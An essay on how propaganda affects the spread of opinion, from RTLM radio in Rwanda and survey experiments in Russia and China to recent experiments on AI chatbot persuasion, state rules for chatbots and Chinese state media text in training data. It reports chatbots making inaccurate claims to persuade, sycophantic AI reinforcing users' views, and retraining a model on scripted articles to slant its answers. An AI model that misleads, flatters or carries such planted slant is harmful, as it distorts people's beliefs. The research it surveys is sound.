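Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had taken over Rwanda's government organised the murder of at least 500,000 Tutsis, members of a minority that made up about a tenth of the population. The radio station RTLM called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. People close to the old regime had founded RTLM the year before, and though formally private, it became in effect the new government's station.

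*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how much of the violence RTLM caused, using the hills as Olken had in Indonesia. The study covers 1,065 villages and compares those in the same small district by the share of each village that the station could reach. It measures participation by the number of people later prosecuted in local courts, which was about 77,000 for organised violence, mainly by militias, and 433,000 for violence by ordinary civilians.

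Full coverage by the station raised the number of people prosecuted by 62 to 69 percent compared with no coverage. Most villages had little reception, so the station accounted for a much smaller share of the national total.

| Type of violence | Share of participation due to RTLM | People |
|---|---|---|
| Militias | 29% | about 22,000 |
| Ordinary civilians | 6.5% | about 28,000 |
| Total | 9.9% | about 51,000 |

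Radio Rwanda, the state station, broadcast much less extreme material, and its signal had no detectable effect. Prosecutions are an imperfect record of who took part. For instance, RTLM's broadcasts may have led to the deaths of people who would have testified, which would make the station's effect look too small. But a later household survey also found more deaths among mothers' children where RTLM's signal was better.

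Most of the effect on militias came from spillovers between villages. A village had more militia violence if a larger share of people within 10 kilometres could hear the station, even if its own reception was no better. These spillovers account for about 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members in the table. Yanagizawa-Drott found no spillovers at longer distances and none for ordinary civilians.

### What the killers said about the radio

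The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that RTLM set off the genocide by giving orders that Rwandans obeyed. He points out in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* that people killed Tutsis all over the country, including in large areas that the station probably didn't reach. Most of the killing also took place before about 7 May, while the most inflammatory recorded broadcasts came later.

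Straus also surveyed 210 convicted and self-confessed perpetrators in 15 Rwandan prisons. Of the 176 who answered whether the radio had led them to take part, 85 percent said it had not. When Straus asked for their most important reason, none named the radio. Most said someone had recruited them in person, usually an official, another local figure or a group of violent men.

The argument from timing is fairly weak, because only four of the 34 transcripts that Straus analysed definitely date from the first month of the genocide. The dispute over range is partly about the power of the transmitter on Mount Muhe. Straus cites a technician's testimony that it was weaker than the 100-watt one in the capital, whereas Yanagizawa-Drott uses official data that list it at 1,000 watts.

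The interviews are harder to dismiss. Perpetrators had reason to shift the blame, and many did blame the authorities, so it is significant that so few blamed the radio. But the interviews could have missed the spillovers, because a farmer whom a militia leader recruited at a bar would not necessarily know that the leader had been listening to RTLM. Straus found that the minority who did say the radio had incited them were more likely to have led the killing, and concluded that the radio emboldened hardliners and helped them coordinate. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence? (2019)*, a later version of the article, reaches the same conclusion. These findings are compatible with an estimate that RTLM accounted for a tenth of participation.

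Danning (2018) argues in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that reception at home is a poor guide to who was listening. People in the region often carried radios to work in the fields, and hillside fields had better reception than the valleys. One Rwandan militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. Danning also removed reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model and found that the model predicted prosecutions in new villages just as well.

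Neither point shows that the station had no effect. If errors about who was listening are random, they usually make an effect look smaller than it was. And even if the station caused a tenth of the violence, adding it to a model that already includes local differences and terrain might improve the model only slightly. But Danning cites another analysis of the same data, grouped by larger districts, that found no significant link between coverage and killing. The 10 percent figure is therefore less certain than its precision suggests.

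### Persuasion or coordination

RTLM may have convinced some listeners that their Tutsi neighbours were about to attack them. It may also have told people who already wanted to kill or loot that nobody would punish them and others would join in. It also threatened Hutus who refused to take part by calling them accomplices of the enemy. Militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the new government, so a frightened man could have joined the killing without believing the propaganda.

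Militia violence looks more like coordination. It barely rose with radio coverage where coverage was low, but increased sharply once a large part of a village could hear the station. This fits Kuran's model, in which people join only when enough others are ready to, although the estimates are imprecise. Some of the perpetrators Straus interviewed also said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities.

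Some evidence suggests that RTLM also persuaded people. The station had less effect where more Hutus had been to primary school or could read, perhaps because they could get other views from independent newspapers. Its listeners in Straus's survey held more negative views of Tutsis, but they may have chosen the station because they already held those views. Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledges that the data can't settle the matter, because beliefs can spread between villages by word of mouth and recruiters can also travel between them.

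Whichever mechanism mattered more, the station helped to unite many Hutus in violence against Tutsis. Part of that unity came from killing the Hutus who disagreed. A poll of Hutus in June 1994 might well have shown their opinions converging, even though the division between Hutus and Tutsis was extreme. Among ordinary civilians, the broadcasts had the most effect where Tutsis made up a small share of the population, possibly because attacking them there carried less risk.

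### Attempts to measure private opinion

Researchers who want to know what people really think under a dictatorship often use a list experiment. They show one random group a list of three items and ask how many they support, but not which ones. Another random group gets the same list plus a sensitive fourth item. The difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who support the fourth item, and in most cases nobody can tell whether a particular person supports it.

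*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in early 2015, when Putin's approval was close to its peak. Russians who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average. Those whose list also included Putin supported 1.92. The difference implies that 81 percent supported Putin, compared with 86 percent who said so when asked directly. Fear of the interviewer didn't seem to explain much of his popularity.

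When Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, they found gaps of 9 to 23 points between direct answers and lists (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023). Similar gaps appeared for Fidel Castro, the dead leader of Cuba, about whom Russians had no obvious reason to lie, so the gaps for Putin may not mean that many Russians had begun to hide their opposition.

| Survey | Figure | Support when asked directly | Support according to the list |
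|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, which researchers call artificial deflation. In the June 2022 survey, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the gap was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro. As a rough estimate, undercounting might explain all but 7 points of Putin's gap, which would put his real support at about 77 percent. With a different kind of list, the gap was slightly larger for Castro than for Putin, so the same correction would leave no hidden opposition to Putin. Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as he appeared in the polls, but they don't rule out some falsification.

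A list experiment also can't reach people who refuse to take surveys. *Why the Discussion of Putin's Support Has Lost Its Meaning* (Yudin, 2024) reports the common complaint that discontented Russians refuse surveys.

Support for the war may differ from support for Putin. On 4 April 2022, Chapkovski and Schaub surveyed 3,000 Russians through an online work platform (*Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, 2022). Asked directly, 68 percent said they supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine, while the list experiment put support at 53 percent. The disagreement index was therefore 0.22 for stated opinion and 0.25, the maximum to two decimal places, for estimated private opinion. *Solid support or secret dissent?*, their published article, has a narrower gap, with 71 percent support when people were asked directly and 61 percent in the list experiment.

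Undercounting could account for gaps of this size, but it is a weaker explanation for why the gap varied with people's willingness to take risks. Among people who disliked taking risks, support was 66 percent by direct question and 46 percent by the list, while among people more willing to take risks the two methods gave similar results.

In a further experiment, 87 percent of people who got most of their news from state television said they supported the war, but their support as measured by the list was about the same as everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub infer that some viewers were saying what they thought was socially appropriate. If that is right, viewers had learned the expected answer from television without coming to believe it more than other Russians did. Viewers chose their own source of news, though, so the comparison doesn't show what television caused.

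The gap may be larger in China. *Do Chinese citizens conceal opposition to the CCP in surveys?* reports that over 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did so in list experiments. The disagreement index is therefore below 0.09 for the direct question and 0.21 to 0.25 for the list experiments. Some of this 20 to 40 point gap could again come from list experiments undercounting support, since the Russian placebo lists were off by as much as 31 points. The study also estimates that fear of repression keeps about 40 percent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the regime.

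Answers about a war also depend heavily on which question is asked. Meduza's *81% of Russians support ending the war 'as early as tomorrow'* (2026) reports a May survey by a Ukrainian think tank, in which only 9 percent wanted to fight on until complete victory. Someone can support the army and still want the war to end, so these results don't contradict the high support in earlier polls.

Changes in declared support over time are also hard to interpret. According to Re:Russia (2025), a website that publishes analysis of Russian surveys, fewer Russians felt obliged to show solidarity with the war in October 2025 than before. People may answer more honestly when that pressure eases, so a drop in declared support could mean that they had changed their minds or only that they felt freer to say what they already thought.

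### When viewers catch the state hiding something

In East Germany's final months, some viewers could check state propaganda against Western news. In the late summer and autumn of 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left for the West through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. State television played the crisis down, while West German news covered it heavily. In *Sometimes Less Is More* (2020), the political scientists Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula combined weekly surveys of how East German viewers rated state television with daily records of West German news coverage. They found that disapproval rose among viewers who could receive Western television and so could see what their own news was leaving out, while viewers without a Western signal had much less chance of noticing the omissions.

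Only a year earlier, when young East Germans watched Western television mainly for fun, it had made them slightly more content with the regime. The same broadcasts could apparently have the opposite effect once the state was visibly hiding a major event. However, the surveys measured opinions of television programmes, and a low opinion of the evening news doesn't necessarily mean that a viewer wanted a revolution.

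Disapproval didn't always lead to action either. Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015) describes a study of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990, which found that access to Western television made no difference to where they broke out.

Censorship can divide a country if only some people can notice it. Most East Germans could, so it probably helped to consolidate opinion there by turning a large majority against the broadcaster and the official account.

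### Beliefs that outlast the pressure

Another way to tell sincere belief from obedience is to look at what people say after the regime falls. Those who repeated a slogan out of fear should drop it, while those who believed it may go on believing it for decades. The test can't show that a belief was insincere, however, because people may also abandon beliefs they sincerely held.

Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth applied this reasoning to Nazi Germany in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015). From 1933 to 1945, schools, the Hitler Youth and the mass media taught children to hate Jews. After the war, it became shameful to express antisemitism openly. Yet in representative surveys from 1996 and 2006, Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to give extreme antisemitic answers to a series of questions.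 Old age can't explain this, because Germans born earlier were less antisemitic than those who had been children under the regime.

This is among the strongest evidence that state persuasion can create sincere and lasting beliefs. Classes, youth groups, radio and film all promoted the same beliefs, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The effect was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties before 1914, which widened an old gap between places, much as radio did with denunciations.

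Even so, extreme antisemites were a minority of the people who had gone through Nazi schools. If, in round numbers, they made up 4 percent of all Germans and 10 percent of that generation, the disagreement index would be 0.04 for the country and 0.09 for the generation. Fifty years later, the generation the Nazis had tried hardest to unite would be more divided on this question than other Germans.

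China introduced new politics textbooks in different provinces in different years, which allows a more precise test of schooling alone. The government had stated in advance which attitudes it wanted the new curriculum to encourage. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni and colleagues report that Peking University students who had studied the new textbooks viewed China's governance more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets. Their views on democracy had also changed. The evidence on behaviour was mixed, so here too stated attitudes changed without a clear change in what people did.

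These students had already left school, and no exam depended on their answers. But the government that had written the textbooks was still in power, so their answers are a weaker test of sincerity than the German ones. The students also attended one of China's most selective universities and had been unusually good at learning what their teachers wanted, so the reform may have affected other teenagers differently.

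The estimate from China measures a gap in views between students who used the new books and students who used the old ones. A successful curriculum moves a generation closer to the official view and further from its elders, unless they already held that view. Suppose 20 percent of older citizens support an official doctrine and a new curriculum raises that to 80 percent among everyone who studies it. The disagreement index is 0.16 within each group. For the whole country, it rises from 0.16 to 0.25 by the time half of all adults have studied the new curriculum, then falls back to 0.16 when all of them have.

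If 1.5 percent of adults are replaced each year, the country will take 33 years to reach that halfway point. The Nazis had twelve.

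## What personalised and conversational AI persuasion does to the spread of opinion

Radio stations, film units and textbook writers send one message to many people, whereas an AI system can hold a separate conversation with each person. It can choose arguments to suit them, respond to their objections and drop arguments that aren't working, at very little cost, and the conversation can stay private. Any of these differences could push opinions further apart or bring them closer together. Since 2025, researchers have published large experiments that directly test some of them.

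### Messages fitted to the person

A broadcaster has to choose one version of its argument, even when different versions persuade different people, as they did in the American army's test of one-sided and two-sided talks. Personalisation means fitting the message to what the sender knows about each recipient.

Personalised AI persuasion could narrow the spread of opinion if it works best on opponents. For example, a campaigner who knew which voters in Izmir would react badly to talk of presidential power could have talked to them about something else. But it could widen the spread if it works best on sympathisers, by giving mild supporters reasons that build on what they already believe.

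Early results favoured personalisation. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the messages matched their ideology, and were willing to donate slightly more to politicians who used them. But people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds, and later experiments measured opinions before and after the attempt to persuade.

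*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, three studies with about 77,000 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The average conversation had seven turns and lasted nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's position.

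Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, about 5 percent of the total persuasive effect, and no method of personalising added more than one point in any experiment. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for holding it. The researchers trained others on data that also included age, gender, ideology and party.

The 0.43 points is only what background information adds to a conversation, where a chatbot without it can still react to what someone types. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also tested what it adds to a single written message. The paper reports two experiments from May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's initial opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message fitted to the person's background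 and views, a six-turn debate, or an interview meant to help people persuade themselves. Most of these moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points. The fitted message did no better than the generic one, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of two points.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a third test, in which chatbots argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki before Poland's 2025 presidential election. People who talked to the pro-Nawrocki chatbot ended up 9.9 points closer to him, on a 100-point scale, than people who talked to the other one. Without personalisation the difference was 1.6 points smaller, but the margin of error runs from 6 points smaller to 3 points larger, so this is much weaker evidence than the British result. Personalisation may have mattered more for turnout.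 It seemed to make Trzaskowski's supporters keener to vote after talking to a chatbot on their side, but Nawrocki's supporters showed no such effect.

Not every study agrees. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which reviews this work, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to. I would still put the gain from personalisation at under a point when the information could fit in a questionnaire. These experiments can't show what an assistant could do after a year of daily conversations with the same person.

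### Two-way conversation

A chatbot can offer anyone with a phone something close to the face-to-face appeals that Lazarsfeld thought mass media needed. This could narrow the spread of opinion, because a chatbot can answer a sceptic's particular doubt, whereas a sceptic can easily dismiss a weak argument on the radio. It could also widen the spread, because people who argue with it may think of better reasons for their own view.

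In the British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. The advantage was 3.6 points, or 52 percent, for GPT-4.5. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, though they used an older model and a different audience.

The amount of information may explain part of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* supports this explanation with its finding that AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human writing speed and reply length, it only tied with debaters who had since received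 extra coaching.

These results suggest that chatbots persuade mainly by producing relevant information very quickly, and only slightly by tailoring their arguments to each listener. If Coppock is right that information moves most people in the same direction, chatbots are less likely to divide their audience. But the role of information isn't settled. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that telling models to concentrate on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT models less so.

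The same paper contains the most direct comparison with broadcast material. In August 2025, chatbots raised the share of Americans who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an advert the researchers had tested earlier. But the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, so some of the chatbots' advantage probably came from having more time to make the case.

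### Testing and revision

The army researchers waited about a week to measure what soldiers had learned from a film, too late to change it for the men who had seen it. An AI system can try several arguments and learn from thousands of conversations in a day. The effect on the spread of opinion depends on what the sender measures. A system trained to produce the largest average shift will probably concentrate on opponents, who have the most room to move. A system trained to keep people talking, or to get them to share messages, may do better by exciting the sender's supporters.

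Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which chatbot replies would persuade people. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. This made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, and a small one became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The gain for commercial models averaged 0.6 points.

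The researchers also estimated the effect of combining all the most persuasive settings:

| | Average shift | Shift among people who disagreed at first | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average setting | 9.4 points | 15.2 points | 16% |
| Most persuasive setting | 15.9 points | 26.5 points | 30% |

If half the participants disagreed at first, the other half moved by about 4 points in the average setting and 5 in the most persuasive one. The gap between them would therefore have shrunk by roughly 12 points in the first case and 21 in the second. So a more persuasive chatbot that pushed everyone toward the same view would bring their opinions together faster. But nobody has tested what happens when people discover that almost a third of what it told them was wrong.

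### Low cost per person

A campaign that pays for each visit has to choose whom to visit, and it often makes sense to skip committed opponents. If conversations cost almost nothing, the campaign can keep trying to persuade those opponents, which could narrow the gap between the two sides, but it can also contact its own supporters every day, which could widen the gap.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children by text. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and were paid £140 an hour. The paper also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold text conversations with the public. No published study appears to have measured how those conversations affected the spread of opinion.

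People's attention is still hard to get. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot outside a paid survey. This limits the value of persuasion that is easy to produce. It also affects who gets persuaded, because a view's supporters are more likely than its opponents to agree to talk with a chatbot that promotes it.

### No shared public message

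People who hear the same broadcast can compare reactions, and opponents can reply to it in public. When an AI persuades people in private conversations, critics have nothing to quote, and the sender can tell different people different things. Those people may then no longer share an account of events to argue about. On the other hand, the sender can keep a message away from the people it would offend. Serbian radio provoked Croatian listeners because they could hear what it broadcast to Serbs. A government could use private messages to rouse a majority against a minority without provoking the minority in the same way, though the minority would be no safer.

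Private persuasion is also worse than state broadcasting at helping to create the appearance of agreement that keeps people silent in Kuran's model. Someone who hears a slogan on every channel can assume that others have heard it too, but a message to one person can't show what everyone else has heard. A chatbot could claim that most people agree with the government, and its user would have trouble checking, but might also have less reason to believe it.

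Chatbots can also push people apart by telling users what they want to hear, even when nobody is using them to persuade. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats this as a bias in the evidence that people see. In a non-political experiment about number patterns, people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident in their guesses. *Pander Score* (2026), a paper on measuring this deference, cites a study by Rathje and colleagues titled *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. If most people's main source of political information came to agree with them by default, their opinions could move further apart without anyone intending it.

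### The same personalisation with different aims

Suppose a government wants to build a dam. On a scale from 0 to 100, half the public rates the plan 30 and the other half rates it 70. A chatbot moves people who disagree with it 15 points toward its position and people who already agree with it 4 points, roughly as in the British experiments. Personalisation adds one point to each shift, which is a generous estimate.

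| What the chatbot argues | Critics | Supporters | Average | Distance between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any conversation | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| For the dam, same case to everyone | 45 | 74 | 59.5 | 29 |
| For the dam, fitted to each person | 46 | 75 | 60.5 | 29 |
| Each camp's own side, same case within a camp | 26 | 74 | 50 | 48 |
| Each camp's own side, fitted to each person | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
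| The other camp's side, fitted to each person | 46 | 54 | 50 | 8 |

With the same model and personal data, a sender who just wants the dam brings the camps closer together, while one who wants division pushes them apart. In the second case, the distance between the camps grows by 10 points. Sending each camp a different message accounts for 8 of those points and requires knowing only which side people are on. Personalising the arguments adds the other 2. Experiments that found a small gain from personalisation are therefore weak evidence of how well AI could divide a public, because they compared personalised and generic arguments for the same position.

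A broadcaster sends everyone the same message, so it can drive two camps in opposite directions only if one of them reacts against it, and such backlash seems to be uncommon. AI could remove this limit by letting a sender give each camp a different message. Party newspapers and leaflets could already do this to some extent, but a chatbot can tailor its message to each household and adjust it as people change their minds. The sender may not have to ask people for their opinions, judging by the title of a recent paper, *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026).

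Kunievsky lists microtargeting among the advances that would let a ruler divide the public faster. With separate messages, a ruler could also privately lower support for their own policy among just enough people, instead of arguing against it on television in front of everyone who supports it. This would be risky, though, because people can save and publish what a chatbot told them.

Experiments by Lin and colleagues give some idea of how far opposing chatbots can separate people who started out alike. The researchers randomly chose which side each person's chatbot argued for, then compared the two groups on a 100-point scale.

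| Vote | People in the comparison | Distance between the groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 points |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 766 | about 10 points |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 523 | about 10 points |
| Massachusetts ballot on psychedelic drugs, people without strong views | 193 | 22.7 points |

The distance was largest on a question that many people had probably thought little about, and smallest in a contest between two very famous candidates. A sender who wants to divide people might therefore do better to create a new dispute than to intensify an old one, much as Alyukov describes Russian television promoting "wedge issues".

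But these figures include people whom a chatbot persuaded to abandon their original side. A sender who tells each camp what it already believes would probably move people less, and the message can even backfire. When Lin and colleagues told the pro-Nawrocki chatbot to avoid facts, Nawrocki's own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival, although some of that shift may be the usual drift of extreme answers back towards the middle.

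### Who moves most

Several broadcasts had their strongest effect on people who were already sympathetic to their message. In AI experiments, the effect has mostly been strongest on people who were not. *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (Science News) reports that voters in all three countries studied by Lin and colleagues moved towards the candidate they liked less. In the debating study, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. The AI's lead over humans was also larger among people who started out less favourable (8.7 points) than among those who started out more favourable (3.7 points).

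When opponents move toward supporters, the distance between the camps narrows, but the disagreement index can still rise if support starts low. Suppose 30 percent of people support a policy. If a chatbot converted 48 percent of the opponents and no supporters changed their minds, support would rise to 64 percent and the index would rise from 0.21 to 0.23.

Some studies exaggerate how much AI unites people because the AI argued participants away from their own views. Argyle and colleagues did this with almost everyone (the last row of the dam table), and Chen and colleagues did it in their second experiment. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), the AI tried to raise belief in a claim among people who rated it below 40 and lower it among those who rated it above 60. In Massachusetts, strong opponents of legalising psychedelic drugs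 moved 14.8 points towards it and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away, so the gap narrowed by about 20 points. Governments don't campaign this way, so studies in which everyone might hear the same case are a better guide to a state campaign. In those studies, opponents still move more than supporters, partly because supporters are already near the top of the scale.

AI persuasion may affect a cause's existing supporters mainly by getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the first experiment, people the models tried to persuade were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had a neutral conversation. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points. The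 models changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who had. The arguments that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures.

In the US election experiment, too, each chatbot made its own candidate's supporters about 2.5 points more likely to say they would vote, with no clear effect on the other candidate's supporters. A campaign like this could bring opinions closer together while making the most committed people more active. Counts of signatures or marchers would then suggest growing division even though opinion polls showed views converging.

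### Feelings about the other side

People who move closer on policy don't necessarily come to respect each other more. Argyle and colleagues asked whether participants saw people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect. Most of the AI messages didn't change these views, even when they moved participants towards the other side's position. The exceptions were the two kinds of conversation about schools, perhaps because the AI often appealed to tolerance in them. Lin and colleagues found that Americans' feelings about Democrats and Republicans didn't depend on which candidate their chatbot had promoted. That comparison would miss any change that both chatbots caused.

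Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, set out to change those feelings. They had 1,983 Americans talk with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue the participant had chosen. The researchers measured how much warmer participants felt towards their own party than the other one, a gap that averaged 47.5 points at the start.

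| Chatbot | Change in the gap, compared with a chatbot from one's own party that agrees |
|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.1 points |
| Other party, agrees | −5.3 points |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.0 points |

The last result is uncertain because it disappeared when the analysis included only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position. A disagreeing chatbot from the participant's own party worked mainly by making people like their own party less. Opinions on the issue didn't change, and the differences in warmth had disappeared at a follow-up at least four weeks later.

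Everyone in this study talked politics with a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the agreeable chatbot from a person's own party increased dislike or just failed to reduce it. Participants found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying. People free to choose may well prefer the agreeable chatbot, and a company that wants to keep its users has a reason to provide it.

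### From paid volunteers to a state campaign

Most of these participants were paid volunteers who gave a chatbot their attention for a few minutes. According to Nature Asia (2025), those in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that in real politics people can ignore a source they dislike and will hear many competing messages.

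The effect on polarisation could reverse depending on who takes part. In the dam example, a conversation raises support by 15 points among critics and 4 among supporters. If 10 percent of each camp talks to the chatbot, the gap between the camps shrinks by 1.1 points. If 40 percent of supporters but only 5 percent of critics talk to it, average support rises by 1.6 points among supporters and 0.75 among critics, so the gap grows by 0.85. The gap grows whenever supporters are more than 3.75 times as likely as critics to take part. Differences in who takes part may also explain why AI appears to work best on opponents while broadcasts often worked best on sympathisers. Even without AI, the Turks whom Bowles and colleagues rewarded for reading the other side's news moved towards that side.

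The effects fade, but not completely. In the British experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report about a third for the American election experiment. A government could repeat the conversation every week, as broadcasters repeated their messages for years. Researchers haven't tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or people tire of them.

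People would also know that a state's chatbot belonged to the state. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people are harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased. Opponents of the government would be the first to suspect it of bias. Censorship could make the chatbot more persuasive by removing sources that people might use to check its claims.

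None of the participants had reason to fear the chatbot either. In a dictatorship, someone who tells an official assistant that the war is a mistake may in effect be telling the police. Many people would therefore claim to support the war, and the system would send them arguments meant for supporters, which would not address their private doubts.

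## Whether AI persuasion will have one sender or many

A state's chatbot matters much less if people can ask a different one. In mainland China, AI already looks something like a broadcasting monopoly, because companies need government approval to offer a chatbot to the public. In the United States, it looks more like a market of rival broadcasters. Many other countries get their chatbots mainly from American or Chinese companies, much as Croatian villagers picked up Serbian radio from across the border.

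### What an AI monopoly would require

A government that wanted a monopoly on AI persuasion would have to control the systems most people use and block the alternatives. If it allowed several systems, it would also need them to favor the same views.

| Condition | In broadcasting | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the systems people use | Owning or supervising the transmitters | Owning, licensing or regulating the companies that run chatbots |
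| Exclusion of alternatives | Jamming, receivers that get only official stations, penalties for listeners | Blocking foreign services, penalties for getting round the block |
| A common slant | Every station carries the same news | Every system follows the same rules or learns from the same text |

Radio transmitters were large, expensive and easy to find, and so are the data centres that run the biggest AI models. But a trained model is a file that people can copy. Some developers publish their models, and anyone with a powerful enough computer can run these "open-weight" models offline. Radio had no equivalent, because listeners couldn't copy a foreign station and run it themselves.

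States differed in how much they controlled what receivers could pick up. In the 1940s most Soviet listeners had a loudspeaker on a cable, which played only what the cable carried. Germany's cheap radio could often pick up foreign stations at night, so in September 1939 the government made listening to them a crime. A phone is closer to the German radio. It can show anything that reaches it, so the state has to block foreign services on the network or frighten people out of using them.

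Even complete control of the systems wouldn't guarantee a uniform message, because a chatbot can give each user a different answer.

### Rules on what chatbots may say

China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023. Chatbots offered to the public must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm.

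A more detailed technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to keep one bank of questions that their chatbots should refuse and another of questions that they should answer, including some about China's political system and history. A chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and no more than 5 percent of the second. The limit on refusals prevents chatbots from simply censoring by avoiding politics altogether. They also have to give acceptable answers, which makes them a means of persuasion.

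The leading American chatbots aren't officially available in mainland China, and the national firewall blocks them. People can get round the firewall with some effort.

Messing, a political scientist, ranked nine current AI systems by how favourable their answers about China were, using a language model to compare the answers in pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, was the most favourable in both English and Chinese. Some of its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". The ranking can't show how far apart the models are, or whether the rules or the training data made DeepSeek's answers so favourable.

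Other governments have gone less far. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after it insulted President Erdoğan. The same month, an American executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "ideologically neutral". The order gives companies a reason to please the government but leaves them free to sell the public something else. A chatbot's owners can also change its slant themselves. xAI has acknowledged that a change to Grok's software steered it towards a particular political topic.

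### State media inside foreign chatbots

A government can also influence chatbots it doesn't regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Chinese official text gets into American models. They began with about 730,000 official items. Most were newspaper articles that followed a central government script, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas.

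They then searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 percent, shared long passages with the official items. That is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the official text.

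The companies behind commercial models don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the models had memorised. Given the first half of a distinctive official phrase, models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed it 3 to 10 percent of the time.

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were, almost 80 percent of the time, more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a smaller effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

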